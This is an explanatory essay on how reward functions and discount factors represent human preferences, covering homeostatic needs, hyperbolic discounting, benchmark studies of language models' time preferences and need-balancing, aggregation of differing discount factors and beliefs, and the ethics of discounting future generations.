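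Wanting variety conflicts with what Frederick and colleagues call consumption independence, the assumption that what someone consumes in one period doesn't affect her preferences in another. Under this assumption, her preference between Italian and Thai food tonight can't depend on what she ate last night. Samuelson and Koopmans both saw the problem. Samuelson remarked that the wine he drank yesterday, and would drink tomorrow, affected his choice between wine and milk today.

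Loewenstein and Prelec found preferences that violate a discounted sum when they asked people to plan dinners for three weekends. When the other two dinners were at home, most people put a French dinner on the second weekend rather than the first. When the third weekend was a lobster dinner instead, a slight majority put the French dinner first. Under a discounted sum, the third dinner should not have affected this choice, because it was the same whichever weekend they picked, but people wanted to spread out their treats.

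Adding recent meals to the state handles most cases in which the value of one meal depends on another. If Italian food is worth 5, Thai food 4, and any repeat of the previous night's meal 2 less, the agent alternates. Tomorrow's meal can also affect how much a person enjoys tonight's. The modeller can divide that loss by γ, to cancel the extra discounting, and subtract it from tomorrow's reward. This works if the loss depends on what she actually eats, but not if it depends on what she expects, as when a patient dreads an operation that the doctor later cancels.

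Needs such as food and sleep violate the assumption that a unit of a good brings the same reward however much of it a person already has. *Homeostatic* models make the reward depend on how far each need is from its ideal level. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021), a fixed amount of food brings more reward to an agent that is further below its ideal level, and a penalty to one already above it.

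Suppose a person's "drive" is the sum of the squared distances of her needs from their ideal levels, and reward is the fall in drive. A patient who is four units short of food and one unit short of sleep has a drive of 17. One unit of food reduces it to 10, for a reward of 7, while one unit of sleep earns a reward of 1. Once she reaches her ideal food level, eating another unit earns −1. The state only has to include the current level of each need, though a carer who can't observe those levels must form a belief about them.

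The discount factor has an unexpected role in this model. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the first drive minus the last, so a month of hunger that ended with a good meal would cost nothing. With γ below 1, the discounted return is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …),

where D_t is the drive at step t, and every hungry day counts. A modeller who doesn't want to discount should make the reward equal to minus the drive at each step instead.

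### Goods a person cannot rank

Someone may be unable to say whether a career in music would be better for her than one in law. She isn't necessarily indifferent, because if she were, a slightly higher salary in law should make her prefer law, and it may not. Her preferences then violate completeness. Enlarging the state doesn't fix this, because any reward function still gives each career a number, which ranks one above the other or makes them exactly equal.

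Treating her hesitation as uncertainty about her reward function doesn't capture it either, because there may be no fact about whether she values music more. An agent that was 60% confident that she did might choose music for her or look for evidence to settle the question. A more faithful model uses several reward functions and counts one plan as better than another only if it scores higher on all of them.

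Such a model often leaves several plans acceptable, and choosing carelessly among them can do harm. She might swap the better-paid legal job for music, then swap music for the original, lower-paid legal job. Each swap is permissible, but together they leave her with less money for the same work. She can avoid this if the state also records the options she has given up, because she can then refuse any option that is clearly worse than one of them. That record still doesn't determine which career is better.

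### Errors, uncertainty and richer rewards

Pitis's cliff walk gave reasons to doubt a fixed γ, but Pitis argues that people's behaviour alone doesn't refute discounting, because they regularly violate other standards of rationality too. This argument is weaker for discounting than for those other standards. Frederick and colleagues observe that people who depart from discounted utility mostly don't think they have made an error, unlike many people who violate expected utility theory.

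The answer should depend on how the person departs from the discounted sum. Changing one's mind about the same two payments looks most like a mistake. Someone with the hyperbolic curve above would pay a small fee sixty days ahead to exchange the $100 for the $130, then another fee on the day to change back. Wanting variety, or a holiday that ends well, does a person no harm by her own standards, and an objective that omits these preferences will serve her worse.

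Uncertainty about survival can explain some hyperbolic choices without any error. Suppose a promised reward has a constant daily risk λ of never arriving, but the person doesn't know λ. If her belief about λ is an exponential distribution with mean k, the probability that the reward survives D days is the average of e^(−λD) over that belief:

∫ e^(−λD) (1/k) e^(−λ/k) dλ = 1/(1 + kD).

This is exactly the hyperbolic curve, as the biologist Peter Sozou showed in 1998. In POMDP terms, the risk λ is part of the hidden state, and the agent maximises expected reward without discounting. The curve flattens because a reward that has lasted a long time probably has a low risk of being lost.

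Uncertainty of this kind can explain why people answer differently about near and distant dates when an experimenter asks about both on the same day, but not why someone abandons her own plan as the date arrives. Someone who reasons this way becomes more confident with each day that the reward survives, and after s days her k falls to k/(1 + ks). In the earlier example, if she preferred the $130 when the first payment was sixty days away, then by the day of that payment her k has fallen from 0.013 to about 0.0073. The $130 is then worth 106.6 to her, so she still waits. A mean risk of 1.3% a day is also far too high to be the risk of death, though it might reflect distrust of whoever promised the money.

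Richer rewards can encode history, as they do for promises and meals, but they don't resolve changes in a person's preferences. If the state includes the day, a planner can give day t the weight 1/(1 + kt), which represents the person's preferences on day 0. On day 60 she discounts from that day instead, so her preferences then need different weights. No single utility function over histories matches her preferences on both days, so the designer has to choose which to follow.

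### Language models' own time preferences

People increasingly ask language models for advice about such choices, so researchers have begun to ask the models the same questions. *EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years, and repeated each question 20 times. The yearly interest rate that best fitted each model's choices ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At those rates, a dollar received in ten years is worth 68 cents and 32 cents today, respectively. At their fitted rates, 14 of the 16 models would choose $550 in a year over $500 today.

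The models chose fairly consistently, especially the newer ones, and the user's name made almost no difference. When the prompt specified an interest rate, the models usually followed it. The test therefore measures a default that a user can override, and this default may reflect a view about sensible advice more than the model's own values.

Researchers disagree about the shape of the curve. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that a hyperbola fits GPT-4o's choices closely, and that hyperbolic fits improve as models get larger while exponential fits get worse. The comparison left out models without a consistent curve. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models it tested, including several that reason before answering, did not show the basic pattern of waiting more often when the extra payment is larger or the delay shorter. The studies used different models, amounts and wording,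 so it is hard to tell which difference explains the disagreement.

A model's explanation of its choices is poor evidence about the shape of its discount curve. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model preferred 17 cents in one week to 20 cents in four, but preferred the 20 cents when the earlier amount fell to 16. It cited hyperbolic discounting to explain the switch. The two choices show only that its weight for a three-week delay lies between 0.80 and 0.85, which fits an exponential curve as well as a hyperbolic one. If its discount rate were constant, the model would give money a year away between 2% and 6% of the weight it gives immediate money, making it far more impatient than any model in *EconEvals*.

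Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave small models a standard questionnaire and found values of k below 0.005, several times lower than the human figure. With k at 0.005, an agent choosing between $100 and $130 thirty days later would wait for the $130, no matter when the $100 was due. But reasoning step by step changed how patient the models were, making a 4-billion-parameter model more biased towards the present and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

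They also tested whether 30 models could apply a deadline. The money had to be useful within one to five years, and each model chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, so only the first option could arrive in time. The 4-billion-parameter model chose the second about half the time, depending largely on the order of the options. Leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly in 95–100% of cases. Errors like the small model's are failures of reasoning, and fitting a discount rate to its answers would misrepresent those errors as preferences.

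### Can language models keep several needs in balance?

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku on simple tasks lasting 100 steps, with ten runs per model. Both models could usually keep a single need near its target. With two independent needs, they often kept both near their targets for a while and then drove one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini took larger and larger amounts until the second need was 10,978 units above a target of 100, even though the feedback at each step included a growing penalty.

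In another task, a model divided ten units per step between two goods. Rewards were logarithmic, so each further unit of a good added less. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with a roughly even split, then put everything into the first good from then on, ending with totals of 1,076 and 154. An even split would have given 615 of each and about a third more reward, before counting the separate penalty for imbalance. At the last step, ten units of the neglected good would have added 6.3 to the reward, compared with 0.9 for the good it chose. Reminding the models to balance the goods helped but did not prevent such failures.

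Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including a tendency to repeat earlier actions in the transcript and training on rewards that simply add goals together. Their experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. They also report selected runs without overall failure rates, and both models date from 2024, so the experiment is weak evidence about current models.

*EconEvals* tested newer models on a different kind of trade-off. Each model managed a company and assigned tasks to four workers over 30 periods, with instructions to maximise revenue and keep total pay equal. Complete equality would cost about 30% of revenue. On a scale from 0 for equality to 1 for revenue, 15 of the 16 models averaged below 0.35, with GPT-4.1 at 0.00. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at 0.69. Claude 4.1 Opus averaged 0.19, but it leaned heavily towards equality in some runs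 and towards revenue in the rest, scoring either below 0.4 or above 0.8 each time. Claude 4.5 Opus was much more consistent, choosing almost complete equality every time. The instructions did not say how to weigh revenue against equality, so neither extreme was wrong, and a user who wanted something in between would have had to say so.

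## Can one discounted sum serve several people or generations?

A discounted sum has a single discount factor, but a household, a company or a country contains people with different ones. Even if a different discounted sum represents each person's values exactly, a single one may be unable to represent the group's.

### Two people with different discount factors

Suppose Alice and Bob share a household robot. Alice discounts at 0.9 per step and Bob at 0.5, and the robot maximises the average of their utilities. The table shows the weight on a unit of each person's reward at a given step.

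| Step | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Average weight | Ratio to the step before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.001 | 0.17 | 0.90 |

The ratio in the last column rises towards 0.9 because Bob's weight shrinks so fast that Alice's soon makes up almost the whole average. With a constant γ, every entry in that column would be the same.

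The robot's plans also change as time passes. Suppose it can accept a delivery worth 10 units each to Alice and Bob, or wait one more step for a delivery worth 13 to each. When the first delivery is three steps away, waiting scores 4.67 and accepting scores 4.27, so the robot plans to wait. When that delivery arrives, accepting scores 10 and waiting scores 9.1, so it accepts. A person with a hyperbolic discount curve reverses her choice in the same way, but the robot does so even though Alice would always prefer to wait and Bob would always prefer to accept.

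*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example in which replanning at every step leads to the worst result. An agent has two objectives, work and play. Each step of play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, and each step of work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
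|---|---|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work for ever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work for ever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But the agent faces the same choice with the same rewards each day, so it keeps postponing work and plays forever.

### Why no Markov reward fits

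If Alice and Bob had the same discount factor, the robot could add their rewards at each step and discount the total. Pitis proves that no Markov reward can combine objectives with different discount factors in general, given these conditions:

- The preferences of each person and of the group satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- *Dynamic consistency:* each person, and the group, ranks tomorrow's plans the same way today as tomorrow.
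- *Pareto indifference:* if everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the group.
- The method works for any individual preferences, and each person's preferences make some difference.
- Preferences about the future don't depend on the earlier history.

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that under the first and third conditions, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant, with the same weights in every state.

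The conflict appears when we compare two plans that begin with the same action, so that the immediate rewards cancel out. Let D₁ be how much better the first plan is for Alice once that action is over, and let D₂ be the same for Bob. Before the action, these differences are worth γ₁D₁ to Alice and γ₂D₂ to Bob, so the group's difference is w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂. But the group also has its own discount factor γ, which makes the difference γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂). The two expressions must be equal for every pair of plans. If only Alice is indifferent, D₁ is 0 and γ must equal γ₂, while if only Bob is indifferent, γ must equal γ₁. No γ can meet both requirements, because one person's factor is 0.5 and the other's is 0.9.

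It is easy to construct two plans that one person finds equally good and another does not. Suppose Alice prefers plan A to B and B to C, while Bob ranks them in the opposite order. Some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B for Alice. Bob will not be indifferent between that gamble and B unless the strengths of his preferences mirror hers.

### Letting the weights change

Pitis solves this problem by letting the weights depend on the history. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. In the example, the weights after the first step are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working for ever is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. Playing once more before starting work is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned.

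A second step of play now adds 0.25 rather than 0.5, so the reward is no longer Markov in the original state. It becomes Markov again if the state includes one extra number for each objective. That number is the product of the objective's discount factors so far, each divided by the group's factor. The conditions don't fix the group's factor, but changing it rescales all the weights equally and doesn't affect any choice. When the individual factors are constant, the step number determines every weight, so the agent needs to track only that. The extra numbers are necessary when the factors vary with the state or action.

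This makes the robot consistent but puts Bob at a disadvantage. After ten steps, Alice's weight is about 357 times his. Bob might accept that at the start, when he cares little about step 10, but when step 10 arrives, he will care about it as much as he did about the first step. The problem is worse for successive generations because the first generation's weights would bind people who never agreed to them.

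Pitis therefore suggests a compromise called historical discounting. At each step, the agent keeps a share of the weights carried forward and takes the rest from people's present preferences. The next table shows this for an agent whose preference gradually shifts, over ten steps, from playing constantly to playing once every ten steps.

| Share carried forward | What the agent does | Value by the first step's preferences |
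|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then every tenth step | 2.635 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every tenth step | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every tenth step | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 |

With a share of 0.98, the first decision-maker loses almost nothing, and the later preferences still eventually determine the decisions. Her loss is small because she heavily discounts everything after step 50. If she discounted very little, she would lose more by handing over control.

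### When people disagree about the world

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) drops this assumption. It represents each person's outlook as a separate POMDP, with the same actions and observations but possibly different beliefs and utilities. It then examines which policies are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one person by that person's own beliefs without being worse for another by theirs.

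Suppose the robot is about to receive a cake. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. If the robot always splits the cake, both get 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

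A robot with fixed weights on their utilities can't carry out this bet, because it would treat red and green cakes alike. Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some starting weights, it chooses each action to maximise

w₁ P₁ E₁[U₁] + w₂ P₂ E₂[U₂].

P₁ is the probability Alice's beliefs assigned to the observations so far, given the robot's actions, and E₁[U₁] is her expected utility under her updated beliefs. P₂ and E₂[U₂] are the corresponding quantities for Bob. With equal starting weights, observing a red cake shifts the weights to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob.

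| Decision after a red cake | Score with fixed equal weights | Score with shifted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gets the whole cake | 15 | 27 |
| Split the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Bob gets the whole cake | 15 | 3 |

The second half of the cake is worth only half as much as the first, so the bet is worthwhile only if Alice and Bob disagree enough that each is more than two thirds sure. If each were 60% sure, the chance of the whole cake would score 0.6 × 30 = 18, less than the 20 for a certain half, so the robot would split the cake.

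The proof turns the problem into a single POMDP in which a hidden coin flip decides at the start whether the world works as Alice believes and her utility counts, or as Bob believes and his utility counts. The starting weights are the coin's probabilities. The weights then shift through ordinary belief updates about the coin. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, observations give no evidence about how the coin landed, so the weights stay fixed, as Harsanyi's theorem requires.

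Small differences in forecasting can add up to a large shift in weight. Suppose Alice gives each of 100 cakes a 60% chance of being red, Bob gives each a 40% chance, and 60 turn out red. Alice's weight is then about 3,300 (1.5²⁰) times Bob's.

Critch and Russell don't restrict how utility depends on the sequence of states, so their rule also covers people with different discount factors. If each utility is a discounted sum, the weight on person i's future value at step t is

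w_i × γ_i^t × P_i.

If Bob's discount factor is 0.5 and Alice's is 0.9, his beliefs would have to make each observation 1.8 times as likely as hers do for his rewards to keep the same weight relative to hers.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell tried the rule on a small grid representing a frozen lake. One person believed that every move would succeed and wanted the agent to reach goal 1. The other believed that moves failed a fifth of the time and wanted goal 2. When every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successes in a row. When the ice was slippery, the agent's first move failed, which the first person had considered impossible, and the agent went to goal 2. The experiment confirms that the mechanism works as designed, but it doesn't test whether people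 would accept it.

### Is it fair to reward the better forecaster?

The rule sensibly makes the agent use the better forecaster's beliefs, but it also makes the agent care more about that person's interests. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, acknowledges that this is counterintuitive and replies that people who reject it pass up bets that both sides find attractive. That is a good answer for two well-informed parties negotiating a contract, but a poor one for a patient whose wishes would count for less because she misjudged her own illness.

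The bet is also attractive to Alice and Bob only because at least one of them is mistaken. It produces 30 units of utility in total whatever the colour, while splitting the cake produces 40. A robot that considered red and green equally likely would expect the bet to give each person 15 instead of 20. Pitis similarly objects that the bargain serves people badly when the agent knows more than they do, and recommends trying to reconcile their beliefs first. Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob have already tried this, know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

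Pareto optimality doesn't determine the starting weights either, because, as Critch points out, a policy that serves one person and ignores the other is also Pareto-optimal. People also have to keep to the bargain after losing the bets. In the frozen-lake experiment, the losing person's own estimate of future reward fell sharply once the agent turned away, and Desai and colleagues warn that such a person may want to end the cooperation.

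### Does later well-being count for less?

Future generations can't take part in any bargain, so someone alive now has to decide how much weight they get. A pure time preference would count their well-being for less only because it comes later. A separate reason to discount future goods is that later people may be richer and so benefit less from additional goods. That reason doesn't justify discounting well-being itself, since a headache is as bad for a rich person as for a poor one.

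The case against pure time preference starts from impartiality. If two people in different years have the same headache in otherwise similar circumstances, it is hard to see why the year should affect the value of curing it. Ramsey attributed the contrary view to "weakness of the imagination", and Heal quotes the economist Roy Harrod, who called discounting "a polite expression for rapacity".

Greaves adds an argument from the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose Sarah could live either in this century or in the next. Her life would go slightly better in the next, and nobody else would be affected, so the later life seems to be the better outcome. But if well-being loses 1% of its weight each year, it keeps only 37% of its weight after a century, and Sarah's later life would have to be 2.7 times as good to count as an improvement.

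Past events cause a further difficulty. If the discount runs backwards as well as forwards, a death 500 years ago was 152 times as bad as one today. If it applies only to the future, people will regret choices they made without error. Greaves imagines someone who, on Monday, discounts each further day by 60% and so prefers one doughnut on Tuesday to two on Wednesday. On Wednesday he counts both days equally and wishes he had chosen two. Greaves considers this less serious than abandoning a plan halfway, because the person never tries to reverse his decision while he still can.

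One of several arguments for discounting future well-being is that humanity may not survive to enjoy it. The Stern Review discounts well-being by 0.1% a year because of this risk. This is a good reason to discount, but it doesn't imply that later well-being is worth less if it occurs.

Another argument is that equal weight would demand too much of people alive now. Greaves cites a calculation by the economist Kenneth Arrow in which, under plausible assumptions, the present generation would have to save more than two thirds of its income. A simple growth model shows what drives such results. Suppose capital earns a constant return R, income is proportional to capital, and people save a share s of income. Consumption then grows at a rate of sR, and the Ramsey equation gives

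s = (R − δ)/(ηR).

With no pure time preference, δ is 0 and s is 1/η, which is two thirds if η is 1.5. Raising δ to 1% lowers s only to 53% if the return is 5%. Keeping δ at 0 and doubling η to 3 lowers s to a third, because extra consumption then does much less for the richer people who come later. In this model, a high saving rate is therefore at least as much a reason to reconsider η as to adopt a pure time preference. Greaves reports that some economists draw the same conclusion about Arrow's result.

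People also have special obligations to those close to them, and Arrow thought this could justify giving the present generation priority. Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit replied that such obligations limit what morality can demand of someone, but don't make a stranger's well-being less valuable. A constant discount rate is also a poor model of these obligations. A stranger born 200 years from now is hardly closer to us than one born 500 years from now, but a rate of 1% gives the first about 20 times the weight of the second.

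The familiar technical argument for discounting, that an endless sum of well-being may be infinite, justifies only a very low discount rate. Greaves notes that if well-being is bounded, even 10⁻¹⁰⁰% a year is enough to keep the sum finite. Heal describes an alternative without discounting, which ranks one future above another if the first future's running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead.

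Finally, some economists argue that a democratic government should discount because its voters do. But a voter who neglects her own old age has expressed no view about other people's lives. The argument also depends on the government having a duty only to present voters, while the economist Arthur Pigou thought it should also be a trustee for the unborn. Averaging the discount factors of everyone alive would still give no say to the people who bear the later harms.

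### A harm 500 years away

Over a few years, a pure time preference of 1% hardly matters. Over centuries, it can decide almost everything.

| Pure time preference per year | Weight after 100 years | Weight after 500 years | Deaths in 500 years that count the same as one now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| 0.5% | 0.61 | 0.082 | 12 |
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.0066 | 152 |
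| 2% | 0.13 | 0.00004 | 24,400 |

At a discount rate of 1% a year, a policy that saved one life today and caused 150 deaths 500 years from now would count as an improvement. Someone who thinks that is wrong has a reason to reject the rate, even if it seems modest over her own lifetime. In a POMDP with weekly steps, a γ of 0.9998 implies a rate of about 1% a year. A γ of 0.999, which seems like slight discounting, would make one death now outweigh nearly 200 billion deaths 500 years from now.

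When people disagree about the discount rate, how we combine their answers matters as much as the answers. Suppose one adviser recommends an annual rate of 0% and another recommends 2%. Averaging the rates gives 1%, so a harm in 500 years has a weight of 0.0066. Averaging the two advisers' weights for that harm instead gives 0.50, 76 times as much. As with Alice and Bob, the more patient view dominates the average weight in the long run.

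The economist Martin Weitzman used this second kind of average for uncertainty about the discount rate on goods, and concluded that the effective rate should fall over time towards the lowest possible value. Christian Gollier pointed out that averaging the future amounts equivalent to one unit now gives the opposite result. One unit now is equivalent to 1 unit in 500 years at a rate of 0, and to 24,400 at 2%. The average is about 12,200, so a unit in 500 years would have a weight of about 1/12,200. The two methods differ in the date at which they give the rival views equal weight. Greaves finds that economists broadly agree that something like Weitzman's conclusion is right, but not on the reasons or the exact conditions. That debate is mostly about uncertainty over facts such as future growth, so it doesn't settle how to average moral views.

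### What experts recommend

*Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 200 academics who had published on discounting, asking for their advice to an international organisation evaluating public projects with effects over more than a century. For the rate of pure time preference, the most common answer was zero, the median 0.5% and the mean 1.1%. The researchers concluded that the experts had not reached the broad consensus on a zero or near-zero rate that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had described in 2014.

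The experts agreed more about the overall discount rate on goods. Their recommendations ranged from 0 to 10%, with a median of 2% and a mean of 2.3%, but more than three quarters considered 2% acceptable. Most didn't simply add up the terms of the Ramsey equation. Some adjusted for uncertainty or for the rising relative value of goods without a market price, and others wanted rules about sustainability or public participation.

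Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023) later put similar questions to philosophers. In *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, they report strong support for the same 2% rate, although the philosophers differed from the economists about how ethics should enter the analysis. The sample was small, with 29 philosophers according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*.

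Two experts who agree on a 2% discount rate can still disagree greatly about future people. One might base the whole 2% on expected growth, while the other attributes 1% to growth and 1% to pure time preference. They give nearly the same weight to a sum of money in 500 years. But the first gives full weight to a death or a year of pain at that date, while the second divides its weight by 152.
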